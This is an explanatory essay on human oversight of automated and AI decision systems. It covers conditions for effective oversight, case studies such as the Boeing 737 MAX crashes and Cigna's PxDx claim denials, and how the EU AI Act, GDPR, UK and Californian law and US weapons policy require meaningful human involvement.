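Some designers reverse the roles and have an AI system criticise a person's decision. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* recommends this for tasks that are risky and complex. A person leads the work and makes the decision, while the AI looks for weaknesses in her reasoning and offers other interpretations to counter human bias. For example, a doctor might enter her diagnosis and have the AI list the symptoms it does not explain. The recommendation comes from a conceptual framework, and its supporters would still need to test whether doctors decide better with such a critic.

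An AI critic has an advantage over ordinary AI advice because the doctor forms her own view before the machine responds. But it is meant to catch her errors, whereas a human challenger is there to catch the system's. The AI's criticism can also be wrong, and automation bias may lead her to abandon a correct diagnosis. A hospital that uses an AI critic still needs someone to check its objections.

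## What makes a person's power to intervene real?

An overseer has real power to intervene when she can change the outcome (causal power), knows when and how to do it (epistemic access), is in a fit state to act (self-control) and wants to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out these conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four.

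What a person needs in order to intervene depends on the system. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button. For someone using a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough to be able to disregard a ranking and report the problem to the supplier.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. So an organisation that withholds knowledge or control from its overseer cannot fairly blame her for the resulting harm.

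The definition's weakness is that it requires the overseer to have "sufficient" knowledge and power, which means enough to do the job. The four conditions are good for exposing oversight that cannot work, but an organisation still has to measure how many errors she catches to show that its oversight is effective.

### Knowing what the machine is doing

Epistemic access means the overseer knows enough about her situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The pilots of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX lacked this knowledge on 29 October 2018, when their plane crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board.

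The plane had an automated system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which was conventional software rather than AI. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if the sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the tail to bring the nose down. On this flight the sensor's reading was false. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS pushed the nose down again about five seconds after they released the switches.

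Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the short computer course for pilots moving from older 737s did not mention it. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and cut the power to the motor that moves the tail. But the Lion Air crew also had conflicting speed and height readings and a stall warning that shook the controls. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without cutting the power. He then handed the controls to his first officer, who could not keep the nose up.

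A different crew had flown the same plane with the same fault the day before. They cut the power and landed safely, reportedly on the advice of an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit. The fault was therefore survivable, but only if somebody worked out the remedy without knowing the cause.

Training can supply some of this knowledge, especially if trainees practise on a system that makes mistakes. Sterz and colleagues also recommend expertise in the task itself, displays that people can interpret, and explanations of the system's output. They add that an overseer may need to understand the system's input too. A pilot who knew that MCAS relied on one sensor would have had reason to doubt it when the instruments disagreed.

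### Being able to change the outcome

Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give her this power, such as a stop button that doesn't work.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault. On 10 March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX met the same problem and cut the power to the tail motor. They then had to move the tail by turning a wheel in the cockpit by hand, but the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew apparently switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

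The crew had left the engines at take-off power, which made the wheel harder to turn. American investigators thought the official Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the pilots' performance. But Boeing had also removed a safeguard. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic system from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this for MCAS, so a pilot's most natural reaction no longer stopped the system.

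Boeing's redesign restored pilots' knowledge and control. MCAS now compares two sensors and activates only once each time the nose rises too far. It can no longer move the tail further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column. Pilots also practise the fault in a simulator.

### Having time to look

Sterz and colleagues note that a lack of time undermines epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, although time is not one of the four conditions. American health insurance offers an example on a much larger scale than a cockpit.

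Many US states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest insurers, used software called PxDx in some of these reviews to flag claims for procedures that were not on its list for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

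At that speed, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or 78 doctors working full time for the two months. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that period. Even if she had done nothing else for 320 working hours, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

One patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that his doctor ordered for bone pain, and it confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

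Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, said that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each one by hand would be inefficient. His argument doesn't justify describing the refusals as a doctor's judgement, though it may be a reasonable one for letting software refuse some claims.

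Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. The judge also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

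In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they asked the court to give the two remaining named plaintiffs until 29 October to file their brief for a class action. A similar case against Cigna was under way in Connecticut.

### Being fit to act

Self-control means that the overseer can choose and carry out any course of action open to her. She may lose it through exhaustion, drugs or illness, or because the job is so dull that an ordinary person could not stay attentive.

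Shortly after midnight on 23 March 2011, two airliners landed at Reagan National Airport in Washington without help from the control tower. The only controller on duty had fallen asleep during his fourth overnight shift in a row. He had the equipment and training to guide the planes, and there is no reason to think he wished anyone harm. Nobody was hurt, and the US transport secretary ordered a second controller for the overnight shift.

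Obvious remedies include a second person, rest, shorter shifts and more varied work. Telling a tired person to concentrate does little to help. The Uber operator in Tempe is harder to classify because, although monotony makes attention drift, she also chose to stream a television show.

A person can act by reflex and still have self-control. If a worker slams the stop button when a robot is about to injure a coworker, Sterz and colleagues would count her as self-controlled, because she acts on her decision, even though she makes it in a split second.

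### Wanting to reduce the risk

An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could have full knowledge and control, and use both to reject applicants of colour whom the system ranked highly. More commonly, an overseer's employer gives her a second goal that conflicts with reducing the risk. Sterz and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who must prevent unfair hiring but also invite only the best candidates. If she can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, she has a reason not to correct it.

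The health news site STAT reported a conflict of this kind in 2023. It said managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the nH Predict algorithm estimated. An employee with such a target has a reason to agree with the algorithm even when she thinks a patient needs a longer stay. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage.

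An employer can reduce these conflicts by separating the two jobs and by judging overseers on how accurate their decisions are. It should also make the work feel useful, because Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may override a system just to feel needed. Intentions are still the hardest of the four conditions to verify. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but has to infer an overseer's intentions from their actions and from how their employer pays and treats them.

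### What an organisation adds or takes away

The targets an employer sets may leave an overseer little real power to intervene, whatever her formal powers. An article on the legal website Mondaq distinguishes the control that a policy describes, the mechanism that makes it work, and the evidence that it worked. A reviewer who is allowed to reject any output but has to clear several hundred items by the end of the day has the control on paper but lacks the mechanism to make it work.

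Suppose the hypothetical welfare office expects its caseworker to finish 60 files in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes. She must also write a report that takes 20 minutes whenever she overrides the system, but not when she agrees with it. The reports for five overrides take 100 minutes, so she finishes about 12 files fewer than her target. She will soon notice that agreeing saves time, even if nobody has told her to agree.

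Sterz and colleagues note that having to explain a decision can make people more attentive, but can also deter someone from intervening when she suspects an error and cannot yet explain why. It would be fairer to ask for reasons on a random sample of decisions, including those where she agreed with the AI, and to lower the target to allow time for writing.

She also needs evidence from outside the system, such as the cleaner's earlier payslips. If the screen shows only a score and a confidence level, she has nothing to compare them with, and extra time will not help much.

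Finally, authority to change one result is different from authority to stop the system. A caseworker who can only correct the cleaner's file leaves the faulty rule in place. The office could let her suspend all refusals based on irregular earnings until a supervisor has examined the rule. Some suspensions would be mistaken and delay sound decisions, so the office should set a deadline for the supervisor's answer. It should not punish a caseworker who had good grounds for a suspension that proved unnecessary.

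Sterz and colleagues count a stop button as a real option even if pressing it would needlessly halt a whole production line. But a worker who expects to lose her job for pressing it may be no more likely to use it than a broken one.

### Control without anyone standing by

Sterz and colleagues examine the overseer, whereas *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) examines the whole arrangement of people and machines. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons and still has no universally accepted definition (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

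Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, and would behave differently if these were different. For example, software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies failed to track the relevant facts because it was detecting snow in the background. It classified the original photographs correctly, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

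The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may hold her responsible for those effects. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition.

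Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control sometimes lead to a different verdict from the four conditions for effective oversight. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon into an area where he has good reason to believe it will attack only lawful targets. Nobody can intervene after launch, so the attack has no effective overseer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such a weapon could in principle be under meaningful human control, because people can exercise control through preparation and design. They doubt that current weapons and training are good enough.

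The verdicts also differ if the commander knows that the weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is under his control, since it does what he wants and he is clearly responsible. Sterz and colleagues would consider him an ineffective overseer, because he does not intend to reduce the risk.

The two accounts identify different failures in the 737 MAX case. Under the four conditions, the Lion Air pilots lacked knowledge. Under the tracking condition, MCAS itself was at fault because it responded to a false reading instead of the plane's real position. Tracing then leads back to the designers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft will let him do his duty, and that designers must not make this check impossible or unduly difficult. Boeing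 had left MCAS out of the manual, so pilots could not check it.

The drawback of tracking is that somebody must first decide whose reasons are relevant. As former employees described it, PxDx responded well to Cigna's wish to refuse certain claims cheaply, but poorly to a doctor's reasons for ordering a test.

### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood distinguish preventive control from oversight, which works through governance or later review. Under this distinction, a system can be safe without an effective overseer. A car's fuel injection works too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers can set limits in advance because they understand the system and the conditions it will meet.

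The distinction also shows the limits of an auditor who examines last month's decisions. She may meet all four conditions, since she can reduce future risk by finding a faulty rule and having it changed. But she has no control over harm already done, so whether her work is enough depends on whether the organisation can reverse that harm. A welfare office can pay missing rent support later, but the payment may come after a tenant has lost her home.

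Manheim and Homewood are also more willing than Sterz and colleagues to conclude that no person can oversee a system effectively. If an AI system changes the code of a complex program, even the program's developers may not understand the effects, so watching the changes in real time achieves little. Adding reviewers can make up for lapses of attention, but not for a lack of knowledge that they all share. Sterz and colleagues would look for ways to supply the missing epistemic access. Manheim and Homewood want the developer or deployer to show that its supervision is adequate for the risk, and they warn that supervision of some systems may never be adequate.

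As a rough measure of supervision, they suggest multiplying three rates:

coverage × detection × remediation

Coverage is the share of cases that the supervision reaches, detection is the share of failures it finds among those cases, and remediation is the share of those detected failures that somebody corrects. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. If patients with wrongful refusals appeal at that rate, appeals can correct at most 5% of the mistakes, even if reviewers find and reverse every one they see (5% × 100% × 100%). Van Terheyden's outside reviewer may have met all four conditions, but could help only a patient who had persisted that far.

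### What each role needs most

All four conditions apply to every overseer, but the one most likely to be missing depends on her role.

A safety backstop has no time to learn or to ask permission, so she must already know what the system does and have a control that works at once. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS movement within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Giving a backstop more documents to read during an emergency would only slow her down.

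A cooperative team member usually has more time, but she needs a source of knowledge other than the AI. Without one, she can add little except her agreement. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims sent for automatic refusal lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. Even with more time to review such a claim, a doctor would still need the medical record.

An adversarial challenger needs independence and a right to an answer. The doctor who reviewed van Terheyden's case did not work for Cigna and could read his record. Without a right to an answer, a challenger may win individual cases while the faulty method continues, as happened with Robodebt. The organisation should therefore have to correct the fault or explain by a fixed date why it will not. Speed matters less for a challenger. Van Terheyden waited seven months after his test for the reviewer's decision, though a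 patient who needed approval before treatment could not have waited that long.

Whatever the overseer's role, an outsider may try to make her a weak point. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that attackers may deceive, bribe or coerce her. Deception takes away her knowledge, coercion takes away her self-control, and a bribe takes away her good intentions. An organisation that relies on her to keep a system safe therefore has to protect her as carefully as it protects the system.

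## What does the law require of the person who oversees?

Laws deal with human oversight in two ways. Some, such as the EU's AI Act, require an organisation to have a capable person watch an AI system and to give her the means to stop it. Others restrict important decisions in which no person has really taken part. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. If the overseer is incompetent, the company breaches its duty under the AI Act to have a capable one, and a court applying Article 22 may treat the decision as if no person had taken part.

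None of these laws uses the terms team member, backstop or challenger, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Instrument | What it covers | When it applies | Role it mainly presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Safety backstop |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Important decisions about people, made solely by automated means | Since May 2018 | Challenger, when the person affected asks for one |
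| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Important decisions without "meaningful human involvement" | Since February 2026 | Challenger, when the person affected asks for one |
| California's SB 947 | Disciplining and dismissing workers | From 1 July 2027 | Team member with evidence of her own |
| California's privacy regulations | Important decisions about work, credit, housing, education and health care | From 1 January 2027 | Team member |
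| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Current text dates from January 2023 | Safety backstop, after a commander has set the limits |

### What the provider must build

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including those that rank job applicants, score borrowers or assess claims for public benefits. The hypothetical welfare office would therefore be using one. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Before selling it, the provider must also identify the oversight measures it needs. The provider builds some of these into the system where technically feasible, and may leave others to the deployer.

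The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the overseer several powers, including a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. In full, the system must enable her, "as appropriate and proportionate", to

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
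- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The first three abilities concern knowledge and the last two concern power over the outcome. Article 14 therefore covers two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. An overseer who is exhausted, or whose bonus depends on agreeing with the system, could still have every ability on the list.

Most of the list describes a safety backstop. A team member would also need to interpret and override outputs, but Article 14 does not require a person to contribute to each decision. The welfare system could send its letters overnight, as long as the supervisor could monitor it properly and reverse a refusal. Article 14 also does not give a challenger the right to an answer. Under Article 86, the person affected can ask the deployer to explain what part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously harms him. The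 cleaner could use that explanation to dispute his refusal, but Article 86 does not require anyone to reconsider it.

An inspector can prove some breaches of Article 14 by examining the product, such as a missing stop button or a screen that shows a score with no way to reject it. Proving that oversight is not "effective" is much harder, because effectiveness depends on how people behave. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with such a requirement.

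### Whom the deployer must appoint

The deployer's main duty, in the second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26*, is to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the deployer controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months.

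For an overworked caseworker, the most promising word in Article 26 is "support". She could argue that a target of 60 files a day denies her the support she needs. But the article sets no minimum time per case, and a court would have to decide how much support is necessary.

An authority could show that a deployer broke Article 26 by comparing the deployer's policies with its records. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to an organisation chart and assume this is enough. Better evidence would include training records, written authority to override, and logs of how long each review took. If the logs showed an average of 1.2 seconds per refusal, as Cigna's documents reportedly did, the deployer would struggle to argue that anyone had reviewed the cases. A low number of overrides would be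 weaker evidence of a breach, because a good system needs few.

Companies that breach either article face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, such as by comparing faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

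A hypothetical system scans 100,000 faces, ten of which belong to wanted people. It finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags about 100 other people, or one in 1,000. If a single officer wrongly confirms 10% of the false matches, about ten innocent people are stopped. If a second officer must also confirm each match, and has the same error rate but makes unrelated mistakes, about one innocent person is stopped. But the same resemblance may fool both officers, and then the second check achieves little. Requiring two confirmations also loses some true matches. If each officer independently rejects one true match in ten, both confirm about seven of the nine.

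The law does not specify how separate the two checks must be. According to the Act's introductory recitals, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. Although a log can prove that the second check never took place, it cannot prove that the second officer looked at the face before clicking.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

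### A duty to be aware of automation bias

The AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias. It requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier object that this focus on the provider deals poorly with the causes of the bias, which lie in both the design of the system and the context in which people use it. The provider designs the interface, but it does not set a welfare office's daily target or staffing levels.

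Knowing about automation bias may also change little. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, faulty software misled medical students who knew that alerts were sometimes wrong. A provider could warn about automation bias in the manual and reasonably claim to have met its duty, while the caseworkers continued to copy the scores.

Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias is hard to prove. Proving it requires establishing what the right decision would have been, which is impossible for many decisions. If a company rejects a job applicant, no one can see how well she would have done the job. Even when the error is plain, as in the cleaner's case, automation bias may not be the cause.

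They suggest that future European standards refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly. A direct rule might limit the share of wrong outputs that overseers accept in a test. This would be easier to enforce than a duty of awareness, though regulators would have to choose the limit and make sure the test resembled real work.

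### Later dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. The amendments did not weaken the deployer's staffing duty. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July, has the same wording on competence, training, authority and support as before.

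The Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on how to apply Article 14 and the other high-risk requirements. McClune (2026) complained in a November opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody explains exactly how to comply with the oversight duty or enforce it. This is slightly overstated, since Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do. But deployers still have no official answer to practical questions such as how much training is enough.

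Technical standards may supply some of the detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1). Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The slow progress of these standards was a main reason for the postponement. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a specification on the controllability of automated AI systems in 2024 (ISO/IEC TS 8200) and have been drafting guidance on human oversight (ISO/IEC 42105). Following an ISO document does not by itself create that presumption. Even a European standard would mainly help show that the provider built the system properly, and the deployer would still have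 to prove that it appointed the right people.

### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person affected still has the right to obtain human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

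The overseer whom a person affected by an automated decision can demand is, or should be, a challenger, because her job is to reconsider that decision. But a company can avoid Article 22 by involving a human from the start, which gives it a reason to hire a team member as cheaply as possible. European data protection authorities therefore require her involvement to be meaningful. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises their guidelines as requiring that her involvement be more than symbolic and that she have the authority and competence to change the decision.

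Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, stresses that this duty falls on whichever organisation decides about the person, whether it built the software or bought it. Under a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, the supplier may be making a decision too.

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave her only general information, arguing that it merely advised banks, which made the decisions. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost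 every time.

The judges wanted to ensure that someone had to explain the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling means that a process can still count as automated when a person takes the last step. If a bank employee signs every refusal but nearly always follows the score, SCHUFA has in effect made the decision by producing the score.

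Comparing scores with outcomes could provide evidence of such reliance. If a bank refused 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, this would suggest, though not conclusively, that the score decided the matter. An employee who checked every file carefully might agree with an accurate score just as often. Her decisions in cases where the file contradicted the score would be better evidence. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

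Governments also use scores to choose whom to investigate. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), accepted in its advice on Article 22 that public bodies may do this without specific legislation. They must first examine and counter the risk of discrimination, and a person must then meaningfully assess the selected cases.

### How Uber lost and won on the same procedure

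Uber used software to detect possible fraud by its drivers. According to the company, a specialised team then investigated and closed an account only if two employees agreed. Four drivers who had lost their accounts went to court in Amsterdam and argued that a machine had in effect dismissed them.

De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that in March 2021 the district court accepted Uber's explanation and ruled that there had been "meaningful human intervention". In April 2023 the court of appeal overturned this for three of the four drivers, because Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Turner (2023), a barrister. Uber said that its team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but the appeal judges had no examples or figures to support this, according to WageIndicator's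 *April 2023* summary. No one had spoken to the three drivers before their accounts were closed.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him first, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened. The written procedure was the same for all four drivers, so the outcome depended on what Uber could show had happened in each case. An interview is imperfect evidence, because an employee can listen and then follow the software anyway, but it does at least show that somebody gave the driver a chance to supply information the software lacked.

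In these cases, the drivers did not have to prove what happened in Kraków. Under the GDPR, the organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, and only Uber had the records.

The court also held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision applies only to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. A driver may need to know how the algorithm works to show that the human review was only a formality, but he is entitled to that information only if it was. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which granted a request for this information in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

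The drivers did not get the information as soon as they won. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had failed to obey the appeal ruling for two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, from their union, ADCU.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other decisions, made between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked them over low customer ratings. The French regulator CNIL reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", so it did not have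 to judge the quality of any review. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated blocking.

Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate because low ratings led to only 126 deactivations across Europe in 2021, according to *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς* on the Greek news site Newsbeast. The European Data Protection Board says Uber has since stopped the violations.

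In a new collective action, the foundation Stichting WIE International accuses Uber of unlawfully automating decisions about which rides it offers drivers and what those rides pay (*Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*). An Uber employee could interview every driver the company wants to dismiss, but staff could not review every ride without making passengers wait too long. If the foundation wins, Uber may therefore have to change the system's rules rather than add reviewers.

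### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally automate important decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment on the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

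Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict or evaluate someone's behaviour or circumstances. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gave more detail in its guidance on AI, which predates the Act. Reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation, weigh it against all available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. This partly solves the problem of proof. A high rate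 of agreement is not a breach in itself, but it obliges the organisation to produce other evidence that the reviewers did their job, such as notes on what they checked.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar view in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's conclusion that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Taken strictly, this standard would disqualify many team members, who are supposed to reason with the output. It better fits a challenger, or a caseworker who decides before she sees the score.

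Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on her judgement in the time available. The committee recommended an AI bill, an independent oversight body and prior approval for high-risk systems, but these proposals to the government are not yet binding.

### Corroboration in California

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post that draws on law firms' analyses, lists personnel records, work samples, managers' evaluations and witness interviews as possible sources. If the reviewer cannot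 corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

This duty to corroborate is more concrete than a duty to be competent. A reviewer who only looks at the score has not corroborated it, so the employer needs other evidence on file. The duty makes her a team member who must contribute her own evidence. Its weakness is that "corroborate" directs her to look for support. If software flags a warehouse worker as slow, she may find an old complaint from his manager and stop there, whereas a challenger would first ask whether his scanner was broken.

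The worker must receive a written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output, but he learns this only after the decision. He can also ask for a description of the data about him. He cannot sue under the Act, because only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. If a proper three-hour review cost $180 and the authorities caught one missing review in five, the average penalty for skipping a review would be at most $100, so an employer who thought only about money would skip it.

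California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in regulations that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output to make the decision, analyse that output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis. If any of these is missing, the technology counts as replacing or substantially replacing human decision-making. For important decisions, the business must then give people notice, information on request and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out.

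An investigator can use the definition as a checklist by interviewing the reviewer about the output, looking at which documents she opened and asking when she last changed a decision. If the system is seldom wrong, the first two checks are more informative than the third. Unlike SB 947, the regulations also let a business either have a person really take part or admit that the decision is automated and accept the duties that follow.

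### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets the policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

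The phrase does not require a person to approve each target. American officials have said that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the circumstances, and that judgement can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander may therefore exercise most of that judgement before launch. After that, the person is at most a safety backstop. The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and clear procedures for switching the system on and off. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator.

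This resembles the view of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that people can keep control through preparation and design. Control then depends largely on whether the preparation was good enough. The directive calls for realistic testing against an adversary who adapts. Senior officials must also review most weapons of this kind before the department develops them and again before it fields them, though the deputy secretary can waive that review when there is an urgent military need.

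An internal investigator could prove a breach by finding that a required review or test never took place, or that the weapon attacked outside the area its commander had set. She would find it much harder to prove that the level of human judgement was not "appropriate", because the directive sets no minimum. Outsiders would find it harder still, because the records that would show how much judgement anyone exercised are usually secret. The people in the target area also cannot ask for an explanation or demand that someone reconsider.

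## Is human oversight a safeguard or a cover?

Laws that require human oversight assume that people can provide it. An overseer who can is a safeguard, but one who can't may be a cover, whose main effect is to make a flawed system look acceptable. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He argues that people cannot do what these policies ask, and that the policies therefore often serve as a cover, legitimising bad systems and shifting the blame for them.

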